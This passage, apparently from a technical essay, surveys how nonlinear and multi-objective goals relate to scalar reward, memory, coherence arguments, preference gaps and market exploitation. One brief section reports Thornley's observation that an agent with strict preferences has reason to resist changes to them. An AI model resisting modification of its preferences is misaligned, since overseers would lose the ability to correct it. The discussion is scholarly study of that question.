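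Replacing the constraint with a penalty weight $\lambda$ and maximizing $r_0 + \lambda r_1$ does not single out the best policy for any $\lambda$. Moving right from the left state earns $1 - \lambda$ under this reward, and staying earns 0. If $\lambda$ is below 1 the agent always moves, and if it is above 1 the agent always stays. At exactly 1 every policy is optimal, including the one that breaks the constraint. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent adapts.

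Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) generalize the negative result in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. They show that rewards based only on the current state and action can't capture goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. This class of goals includes constrained MDPs.

The weight can still be useful if it changes during learning, rising when the policy breaks the constraint and falling when the policy satisfies it with a margin. Szepesvári argues that the weight must adapt faster than the policy. In his simulation where the policy adapted faster, it kept swinging between its two extremes. He says that nearly all papers that use two learning speeds make the policy the faster one.

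He also grants that some operators won't accept a randomized policy, because they must be able to explain and reproduce its decisions. But ruling out randomization makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The dependence on the starting state brings back the dispatcher's pump. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and the agent starts on the left. If it replans from there, it treats that start as certain and always stays. To follow the policy that was best beforehand, it has to move a third of the time, still counting the returns from a start on the right that didn't happen.

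## When do nonlinear utilities require memory, and does memory restore a scalar objective?

SER runs into trouble because it applies the utility function to an average over many possible runs, when the agent will live through only one of them. The alternative is to apply the utility function to each run's return and average afterward. This is the expected utility of returns, which the literature calls expected scalarised returns (ESR). The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

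$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G}) \mid \pi]$$

The smaller-return taxi, which judges every run by its worse score, already uses this criterion, so it satisfies all four vNM axioms. It doesn't reverse its preference as the SER taxi did. It values Z at 1 and X at 0, and when each is mixed with Y at even odds, it values the mixes at 0.5 and 0, so it still prefers the one with Z.

An ESR agent can't always choose well by looking only at its current state, though.

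### A choice that depends on an earlier coin

In a small example from Vamplew and Foale, a coin flip decides whether a taxi's first ride is X, with reward (4, 0), or Y, with reward (0, 4). The taxi then chooses X or Y for its second ride, and its utility is the smaller of its two reward totals. A taxi that remembers its first ride chooses the other one next, so it ends every run with (4, 4), for a utility of 4.

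Now suppose the taxi can't see what the coin gave it. If it takes X with probability $q$, it matches the first ride with the other kind half the time, and its score is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4(1-q) + \tfrac12 \cdot 4q = 2$$

for every $q$. Under SER, the same taxi would score 4 with $q = \tfrac12$, because its returns average (4, 4), even though half its runs end in (8, 0) or (0, 8).

The taxi needs a memory here because of the coin. If it chose both rides itself, it could settle on "X, then Y" in advance and would only need to know which ride it was on. Vamplew and Foale note that the running total may add no information in a fully deterministic environment, or where all reward arrives at the end, because the agent then reaches any given state with the same total every time. But even without a coin, no Markov reward can reproduce the taxi's whole ranking of two-ride plans. An agent may therefore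 be able to follow its best policy without memory, even when a reward that reproduced its whole ranking would have to depend on memory.

The order of past rewards doesn't matter, so the taxi only has to store its running total. If it discounts later rewards, it also has to store the number of steps taken.

This memory is also less controversial than the kinds that protected other taxis from money pumps. A taxi with preference gaps has to remember jobs it turned down, and a resolute SER taxi has to remember what a coin might have given it. The ESR taxi remembers only what it has collected, which is part of its final outcome. Even Gustafsson's separability principle allows this, because when the taxi can still reach (8, 0) or (4, 4) after X, it picks (4, 4), just as it would if offered those two totals outright.

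### Paying for changes in utility

Once the agent has this memory, an engineer can turn its objective back into a single reward:

1. Add the running total $\mathbf{R}_t$ and the step number to the state.
2. After each step, pay the agent the change in the utility of its running total:

$$\tilde r_t = u(\mathbf{R}_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}_t)$$

3. Let the agent maximize the expected sum of these payments.

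When the scalar rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $u(\mathbf{G}) - u(\mathbf{0})$. Since $u(\mathbf{0})$ is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect the ranking. This reward is the history-dependent one that Bowling and colleagues describe, with a running total in place of the full history. Kim and colleagues use it in their algorithm, AETDICE.

For the smaller-return taxi, the payments are:

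| Running total | Take X | Take Y | Take Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same ride earns different amounts in different rows, but the reward is Markov in the enlarged state, so ordinary dynamic programming works. If the coin gives the taxi X, its best second ride is Y, as the second row shows. If the taxi chooses both rides, starting with X earns 0 + 4 and starting with Z earns 1 + 1, so it starts with X or Y, which are equally good.

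A taxi that considered only immediate reward would start with Z, the only ride that gives any. Kim and colleagues still prefer this scheme to an older one that gives the entire utility as a reward at the end, because the learner gets feedback along the way. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the running total cancels out of the formula, so every row of the table is the same and the extra memory is useless.

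So the coherence argument applies to ESR too. The smaller-return taxi has a scalar utility over whole runs and, once it remembers its total so far, a scalar reward at every step, even though it has no fixed weights and no Markov reward over its original states fits its preferences.

### A fifth axiom

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues identifies what separates a utility over histories from a reward at each step. It says that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four vNM axioms and one more, temporal γ-indifference, if and only if there is a utility function with

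$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The reward $r(t)$ and the discount $\gamma(t)$ depend only on that step, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The empty history has value 0.

Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on the step. This is easiest to test when the factor is 1. In that case, if the agent will get one of two histories at even odds and an extra step is put before one of them, the agent must not care which one gets the extra step. The smaller-return taxi does care, because an extra X adds nothing before an X but adds 4 before a Y. Bowling and colleagues also prove that if the factor may exceed 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to the memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and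 colleagues. Memorylessness means that past steps don't change how the agent ranks what may follow.

None of the money-pump arguments supports the fifth axiom. An agent that violates only this axiom still ranks whole histories by expected utility, so it has no reason to accept a sure loss. Coherence arguments can therefore justify at most a utility function over histories, and any claim that the agent has a simple reward at each step needs separate support.

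Memory doesn't restore a scalar objective in every case that seems to require it. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1, and aims for a high average total with little variance. Suppose its score is the mean total minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time, which scores higher if $\lambda$ is above 2.

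They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state fixes it. A larger state does let the agent follow the best policy, but the objective also violates independence. With $\lambda = 4$, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. Mixing each with a certain 0 at even odds turns the first into a coin flip between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, and leaves the second worth 0. The preference reverses, so no utility function over histories can represent it, however much the agent remembers. An agent that dislikes risk because it applies a curved utility to each total doesn't violate independence.

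### Is a scalar reward enough?

The theorem grew out of a debate about the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. Roughly, the hypothesis is that maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward can capture everything we mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues conclude that, for Markov rewards, it holds for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the five axioms.

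*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) instead proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel needs to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels, all to minimize one quantity, hunger. The paper says in passing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case of the general problem.

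In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to limiting reward to a scalar. They point out that fixed weights can't select every worthwhile trade-off and that no scalar represents strict priorities. They also argue that vectors are more general, since a scalar is a vector with one component, and a system built for vectors can handle scalars but not the reverse. In their account, evolution optimizes reproductive fitness, but an animal itself pursues food, water, safety and company, with no single objective above them.

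The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities emerge from maximizing some reward, so a goal that no scalar can express is not a counterexample. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and some use of language. The objection about weights is also weaker than it seems, because in the framework of *Reward is enough*, both the agent's actions and the environment's signals can depend on the whole history. The environment could therefore reward the taxi for changes in its smaller total. A scalar reward still cannot express strict priorities or utilities of average returns, because they violate vNM axioms.

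The better argument for vector rewards is that they help an agent adapt when its operator's preferences change. Suppose a taxi's operator stops caring about the smaller of its timeliness and energy totals and starts caring about their sum. A taxi that kept separate estimates for the two objectives can work out its new policy almost at once, while one that learned only from rewards for the smaller total has to start again, because those rewards don't show how much of each objective it collected. This is a good reason to build multi-objective systems, but it doesn't show that their behavior at any one time lacks a scalar utility.

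Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, makes precise how vector rewards can express more than scalar rewards. The designer lists acceptable and unacceptable policies, then sets a minimum expected return for each objective. The rewards succeed if every acceptable policy meets all the minimums and every unacceptable one misses at least one.

In the two-state task from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable policies choose a different action in each state. An even mix of the two acceptable policies takes each action equally often in each state, and so does an even mix of the two unacceptable ones. Any single Markov reward gives both mixes the same expected return, so it can't give both acceptable policies higher expected returns than both unacceptable ones.

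Two rewards are enough in Miura's example, where the first action gives (0, 0), the second gives (1, −1), the discount factor is 0.9, and the two returns must be at least 2 and −8. If the agent alternates between the states, its first return is 0 when it never takes the second action, 10 when it always does, and about 4.7 or 5.3 when it does so in only one state. Only the last two meet both minimums, because 0 is below 2 and a first return of 10 comes with a second return of −10.

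Miura proves that a designer can always find a set of rewards that separates acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable policy does. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

In this example, the second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The extra power comes from limits on average returns, a form of SER. Miura accepts that such tasks can violate independence, while Bowling and colleagues say this task violates the fifth axiom. The two diagnoses are compatible. If only average returns count, the mix of acceptable policies is identical to the mix of unacceptable ones, so independence fails. If whole histories count, the mixes are different lotteries, and only the fifth axiom fails.

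In the second case, memory also restores a single reward. The agent can store its previous action and receive a reward of 1 whenever it takes the other one. Skalse and Abate give a similar task, "always go in the same direction", which no Markov reward captures because an agent that is free to go either way in each state is also free to turn around. Storing the first direction would make it possible to reward only continuing in that direction.

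### Objectives with different discount rates

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an animal can't combine pain and hunger in one signal, because it must respond to pain immediately but can wait hours or days to respond to hunger. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) supports part of this argument. It shows that an agent whose objectives have different time preferences needs memory, even if it simply adds those objectives together.

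His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value with each day of delay. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
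| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it intends to work. The next day, it values playing at 0.5 and working at 0.3. Delaying both options by a day reverses which one the agent prefers, and multiplying the difference in their values by a single discount factor cannot do that. The agent's first-day utility therefore satisfies the vNM axioms but violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom.

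Pitis proves that the problem is general. No ranking that ignores history can satisfy all of his conditions for combining objectives. Each objective, and also the combination, must satisfy the vNM axioms and be dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today as it will tomorrow. The combination must rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and every objective must affect the combination. The method must also work for any objectives, including ones with different discount factors.

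The main step of the proof is short. Compare two plans that begin with the same action and then diverge. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences between their later values on two objectives. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. There are now two ways to calculate the combined difference as it looks today, by discounting each objective first or by combining them first, and dynamic consistency requires the results to agree:

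$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2)$$

If two plans differ only on the first objective, then $D_2 = 0$ and $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal $\gamma_1$. Likewise, plans that differ only on the second objective require $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. So the two discount factors must be equal, and if they are, a fixed weighted sum works.

Pitis's repair is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor:

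$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\gamma_i$$

The procrastinator starts with weights of 1 and 1. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works as planned. A day later, playing is worth 0.125 and working 0.243, and the ratio of work's value to play's keeps growing. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, and including those numbers in its state makes its combined reward Markov again.

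But the repair makes all later decisions follow the first day's preferences. That may suit someone who wants to stop procrastinating, but Pitis finds it much less attractive when the later decision-makers are other people, such as future generations. He suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually moves the weights back toward current preferences. A parameter $\eta$ sets how slowly the old preferences fade.

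He tests it on a version of the example in which the agent comes to value playing every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, the first day's plan never changes and is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With $\eta = 0.98$, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every ten days, which is worth 3.198 by the same standards. With $\eta = 0$, the past has no influence, and the value falls to 2.635. So the first decision-maker loses almost nothing by eventually giving up control. But some dynamic consistency is lost, because a later agent may abandon an earlier plan.

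### When the agent can't see its rewards

A memory of past rewards is useful only if the agent can observe them. An ordinary agent with a single Markov reward needs its reward signal only during training, but an ESR agent that acts on its running total still needs the signal afterward. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learn to fold clothes or open doors while thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment and accelerometers measure their performance. Installing all this equipment wherever the robots work could be impractical, and the equipment might fail.

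One proposed fix is to train a model to predict the missing rewards, but a second example shows that such a model can mislead the agent. In this example, the taxi can skip the coin flip and take a safe option that always ends in (3, 3). If the taxi can see its rewards, it should choose the coin flip, because it can always follow the first ride with one of the other kind and score 4.

Suppose the taxi learns that policy and then has to rely on a reward model. The model has learned the coin's average reward, (2, 2), and outputs it whichever ride the coin gives. The taxi has never encountered a running total of (2, 2), and no policy can now do better than 2 after the coin, while the safe alternative is worth 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent with the model's estimates from the start if it won't see its real rewards later, so that it learns to choose the safe alternative.

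Their note has no experiments, but its worked examples are enough to prove the point. The difficulty arises because the state doesn't record the outcomes of random events. If the taxi's log recorded which ride it had just made, the model could recover the reward exactly. The problem affects an SER agent less, since Vamplew and Foale recommend basing its running total on average rewards anyway.

### Utilities inside and outside the average

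Some objectives combine both criteria. Kim and colleagues write them as

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{G})]\big)$$

The function $f$ turns each run's returns into one or more utilities, and $g$ combines their averages. If $f$ leaves the returns unchanged and $g$ is nonlinear, the objective is SER. If $g$ is a sum, the objective is ESR. If both are nonlinear, the objective is a new one, such as a rule that gives each of two passengers a nonlinear utility for every trip and then balances their average utilities.

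In the example with products of returns, an even mix of two actions is best under SER. Under ESR, the third action is best because its product is 16 in every run, while each action in the mix yields a product of only 9.

These products would result if the first step gave a reward of (1, 1) and the three actions then gave (8, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 8). If the first step gave (2, 0) instead, the totals would be (10, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 8), with products of 0, 15 and 16, and the last action would become the best. Kim and colleagues report the same switch when they make this change.

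AETDICE learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, without trying new actions. Kim and colleagues say that earlier methods of this kind could handle fixed weights and SER but not ESR. Their algorithm handles $f$ and $g$ separately. It adds the running total to the state and uses changes in $f$ as ordinary rewards. It then maximizes $g$ by choosing how often to visit each enlarged state and take each action there. They report that the same algorithm can optimize SER, ESR and the mixed objectives.

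If $g$ is linear, an agent with memory maximizes an ordinary scalar reward, because memory absorbs any nonlinearity in $f$. If $g$ is nonlinear, the agent still applies utility to averages, so it can violate independence even with a perfect memory.

### Several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues add a third place to apply utility, to the reward at each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(\mathbf{r}_t)\right]$$

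Applying the utility function to each step's reward vector suits immediate effects. For example, a hard crash may injure a car's passengers, and many light bumps don't add up to one hard crash. This criterion needs no memory because $u(\mathbf{r}_t)$ is already a scalar reward for the current step.

They also put numbers on their example of workers who share toxic tasks. Each day, a company assigns three employees to three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The employees' skill levels are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and each skill level is the share of the toxicity that the employee avoids. Apart from some random noise, the daily doses are:

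| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The harm from a single day rises most steeply around a dose of 25, and the harm from a 30-day month around 400. If the most skilled employee always does the first task, everyone's typical daily dose stays below 25, but that employee's monthly total is about 525. On any day when a colleague does the task instead, the colleague receives a dose of 28 or 56. A scheduler that considers only daily harm will therefore miss the monthly problem, and switching to monthly totals alone may lead it to accept dangerous days.

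Mertens and colleagues report that the three criteria lead to different schedules, and that counting harm on all the timescales together leads to yet another. A scalar utility can still represent part of this combined objective. Daily harm and harm from the month's actual total are both functions of the history, so a scheduler that remembers each employee's dose so far could add them up and maximize the expected sum. Only the long-run term can't be included in this sum, because it applies utility to an average.

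### What the memory costs

Storing a running total takes only one number per objective, but learning what to do at every possible total is much harder. After 30 rides with a choice of X, Y or Z, the taxi could have about 206 trillion histories but only 496 totals. The number of totals still grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each step adds 0 or 1 to each objective, 30 steps allow up to 29,791 totals for three objectives and almost 888 million for six. The agent may need a separate decision for each total in every state.

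If rewards can take any value, there are infinitely many possible totals. Kim and colleagues point out that the enlarged state space is then generally continuous, even when the original task has only a few states, so solving it exactly is impractical and the agent has to generalize from samples. It may then choose badly at totals it rarely met in training, even though its objective is coherent.

Some utility functions require much less memory than others. A taxi that maximizes the smaller of its two totals needs to remember only the difference between them, because only that difference affects what it should do next. After 30 rides, the difference has 61 possible values, while the pair of totals has 496. A taxi that maximizes the product of its totals needs to remember both.

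Another way to use less memory is a reward machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Events move it from one state to another, and each move determines which reward function applies. A reward machine with a few states could record whether the taxi's last ride was X or Y, but no reward machine can keep an exact count that grows without limit. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines and four other ways of specifying objectives can each express a task that the other four can't. They also suspect that the most expressive methods in their comparison are too hard to optimize in general.

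## Would training or competition remove these exceptions?

An exception can be logically possible and still be rare in practice. Real systems come out of a training process, and some may later rewrite themselves or compete with rivals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three routes by which coherence arguments could change a real agent. Whatever produces the agent may make it more coherent, the agent may reform its own preferences, or more coherent rivals may outdo it. Each route penalizes a different kind of loss:

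| Pressure | What it selects against | Must an exploiter exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | choices that lower the training score | no, but the losses must come up during training |
| Self-revision | losses that the agent foresees and wants to avoid | no, but the agent must think them likely enough to be worth preventing |
| Competition | losing resources that rivals keep | only if ordinary events don't cause the losses |

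### How strong is the pressure?

Omohundro argued mainly that a system that can rewrite itself could notice its own waste and fix it. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that wastes nothing must look from the outside as if it maximizes a utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that even a robot twitching on the ground maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

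Grace replies that the pressure acts on what happens inside the agent. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that favors this exact sequence. But suppose the assistant actually wants to get a good membership and save money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next. It then pays an extra $1 a week for classes its owner can't attend, so it has a reason to change.

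She expects such changes to be small. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve rather than acquire some bizarre new goal. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the problem, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences.

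An agent's makers can have a reason to change it even when the agent has no reason to change itself. Grace accepts that a creature that consistently trades away fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has nothing to fix. But if its owner wouldn't trade away fifteen on any day, the owner has a reason to change it.

Bales is more skeptical. He agrees that developers, selection among systems and AI-assisted research will all push AI toward competence, probably making advanced AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be. But he doubts that these pressures will make it fully unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has benefits that make up for them. Bales doesn't treat this example as decisive, but it is evidence against a strong and general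 pressure toward coherence.

He also thinks that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it appears. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Such an exploiter could instead lie, make threats or trade on better information, and having a utility function wouldn't protect the agent against any of these.

Making preferences coherent also has drawbacks. It takes work that could have gone into, say, better financial reasoning, and maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Self-revision can also produce a successor that acts against the original AI's preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a coherent successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which leaves it worse off by the original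 AI's preferences.

Bales suggests the weaker prediction that advanced systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility in common situations or where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what happens to each exception.

### What training on one score selects for

Developers often train a system on a single number even when they care about several things. The trained system doesn't necessarily have that number as its utility. Training changes the system so that its actions score higher in the situations it meets, and very different preferences can produce the same actions there.

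Suppose developers score the taxi by the sum of its timeliness and energy returns, and in training it always chooses among (5, 5), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A taxi that maximizes the sum takes (5, 5), as does one that maximizes the smaller return and one that puts timeliness strictly first. All three get the highest possible score, so training can't favor one over another. If they then have to choose among (0, 7), (3, 3) and (4, 0) after training, the first takes (0, 7), the second takes (3, 3) and the third takes (4, 0).

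More varied training would rule out more of the alternatives, but it would still test only the choices that came up, and training often fails to find the best policy even for those.

Training on a single score, however, does favor settling undecided trade-offs. Suppose the taxi's designers, who left the weight on timeliness anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, now train it on a score that uses 0.6. X = (4, 0) scores 2.4 and Y = (0, 4) scores 1.6. A taxi that picks between them at random averages 2.0, so training will shift it toward X.

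This can happen without anyone running a money pump. The taxi has no preference between Y and the alternative, so taking Y is a loss only by the developers' score. Training can therefore remove preference gaps that would never have made the taxi worse off by its own standards, and no coherence argument could justify removing those.

The pressure is weaker when a choice is rare. If the taxi faces X and Y once in a million rides, choosing at random lowers its average score by 0.0000004 per ride, which ordinary noise would hide. The pressure also depends on how choices are scored. Developers who wanted to keep the gap could penalize only dominated choices, so that X and Y would score the same.

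When training includes money pumps, it selects against the losses rather than the gaps. The taxi could avoid the losses by learning either Thornley's rule or a fixed weight. It would probably learn whichever is easier, and the fixed weight takes less memory.

### A committee that fills its own gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with preference gaps would do better, by its own standards, if it filled them in advance. The post reverses Wentworth's earlier view that a committee with vetoes has nothing to fix. Its example is about pizza toppings, but the argument also applies to the taxi's committee, whose two members put weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on timeliness. Let X⁺ = (5, 0) be a better version of X.

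| Option | 0.4 member's score | 0.6 member's score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| X⁺ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Both members prefer X⁺ to X, but the 0.6 member vetoes swapping X for Y, and the 0.4 member vetoes swapping Y for X⁺.

Suppose the taxi starts each day with X or Y with equal probability and gets at most one offer. On days it starts with Y, a dispatcher always offers X⁺. On days it starts with X, he offers Y one time in five. With both vetoes in place, the taxi never accepts an offer.

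If the members dropped their vetoes, the 0.4 member would be worse off, because the taxi would give up Y far more often than it gained Y. So they use a lottery in which the 0.6 member gives up its veto and the 0.4 member gives up its own with a probability of one in five.

| Arrangement | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of X⁺ | 0.4 member's average | 0.6 member's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
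| Both vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| No vetoes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.62 |
| Lottery | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

The lottery leaves the chance of Y at one half and moves a tenth of the probability from X to X⁺, so both members gain on average. They hold the lottery once, when they sign the agreement. If the 0.4 member loses its veto, the taxi ranks X⁺ above Y and Y above X. If it keeps the veto, the taxi ranks both X⁺ and Y above X and won't trade Y for X⁺. A utility function can represent either result, and in the second it gives X⁺ and Y the same value.

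Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't compare C with either, some lottery of this kind moves probability from A to B without changing the probability of C. Raising one member's chance of giving way makes C more likely, and raising the other's makes it less likely, so the two effects cancel at some combination of chances. They conclude that an agent has an incentive to keep making such agreements until a utility function fits its preferences.

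This works only if the members agree about which offers are likely and both kinds of offer have some chance of arriving. The agreement must bind them, because the 0.6 member will regret it on any day when the taxi gives up X for Y. They must also be able to reach a bargain in the first place. One commenter describes two castaways waiting for a rescue boat with room for one, neither of whom would agree in advance to stay behind.

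The members also look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is odd, but think it fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a shortsighted agent beforehand.

In the discussion below *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley attributes the loss to the vetoes, not the gaps. If the taxi knows that it can swap X for Y and then Y for X⁺, and it avoids any sequence of trades that scores lower than another under every weight, it won't keep X, because X⁺ scores higher under every weight. It will make at least the first swap without any agreement, and may then keep Y or go on to X⁺. If it doesn't know about the second swap, it never learns that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. He compares it to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agreement then helps only a designer who foresees trades that the agent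 doesn't, and a designer who wants the gaps can keep them.

He adds that filling a gap helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the taxi must choose X or Y. There is a 50% chance that it can trade up to X⁺ if it chooses Y. Otherwise, it can trade up to a better version of Y if it chooses X. Whichever it chooses, it has a 50% chance of ending up with a worse version of something it could have had. If the chance of the first offer is 60% instead, always choosing Y reduces this risk to 40%, and only foresight can reduce it further.

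Wentworth answers that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come, and that small decision trees make this problem look easier than it is. He also points out that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers to keep its gaps.

Thornley then extends his rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the taxi has X, can swap it for Y, and would then have a 50% chance of being offered X⁺. Swapping, then taking X⁺ if offered, averages (2.5, 2), which scores 2.2 at weight 0.4 and 2.3 at weight 0.6. Keeping X scores 1.6 and 2.4. Neither plan scores higher under both weights, so the taxi may keep X without choosing anything it disprefers.

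This is a good reply for a taxi that already has X, but in the dispatcher's example nobody knows at the start which job the taxi will get. The lottery raises the average returns from (2, 2) to (2.1, 2), so the policy with both vetoes is dominated. A taxi that compared whole policies beforehand would reject that policy without needing an agreement among its members. It would then act as if it had settled the trade-off, at least for that day. Thornley and Wentworth therefore disagree partly about whether choosing an efficient plan counts as filling a gap, the question that also divided Wentworth and Petersen.

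Thornley concedes a possibly more serious problem, that an agent's preferential gaps could disappear through small, accidental changes even if closing them gained the agent nothing. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would reverse the preference, because after the change it would choose Y over X. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason, because whichever preference it acquired, it would never make a choice between them that goes against its current preferences. Thornley suggests training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on that.

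### Do markets punish incoherence?

If vetoes leave possible gains unrealized, an outsider could charge a fee for arranging an agreement that captures them. Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who doubt that a market behaves like a single agent to explain why they haven't become rich by setting up the missing contracts. Such contracts may be expensive to design and enforce, in which case the pressure to complete preferences is weaker than the argument suggests.

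Economists have studied a related question, whether markets exploit people whose preferences change over time. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through the case of a consumer with 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the amounts, she values them on the first and second days at

$$U_1 = \ln c_1 + \tfrac12(\ln c_2 + \ln c_3), \qquad U_2 = \ln c_2 + \tfrac12 \ln c_3$$

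On the first day she wants equal amounts on days two and three, but on the second day she wants twice as much that day as on the third. She doesn't foresee this change. Pitis's procrastinator, who always planned to start work tomorrow, reverses preferences in a similar way.

| | One monopolist | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
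| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The monopolist leaves her with less on every day. Competing traders offer her better prices, and she ends up back at (3, 2, 1). A consumer who foresees that she will change her mind also keeps (3, 2, 1), even when she deals with the monopolist.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove this more generally in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behavior. The theorem covers time-separable preferences, which add up a separate value for each period. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that an equilibrium may not exist if preferences over time aren't transitive. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books become plausible when trading is costly,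 but only for people who mispredict their own behavior.

Here, competition among the would-be exploiters protects their target, so she has less reason to reform and rivals have less chance to overtake her. This is nearly the opposite of the popular argument, in which competition drives out anyone a trader could money-pump.

Her preferences can still hurt her. Laibson shows that if she starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), competitive trading again takes her to (3, 2, 1). The total is still 6, so nobody has pumped her, but she is worse off by her own standards on each of the three days. Competing firms won't necessarily educate her either. In a model by Laibson and Xavier Gabaix, a bank that exposes its rival's hidden fees gains no customers, because people who learn about the fees stay with the rival, avoid the fees and keep a cheap account that less informed customers subsidize.

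Another line of research asks which investors keep their wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each investor a survival index:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s \rho(s) \log\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_i(s)}$$

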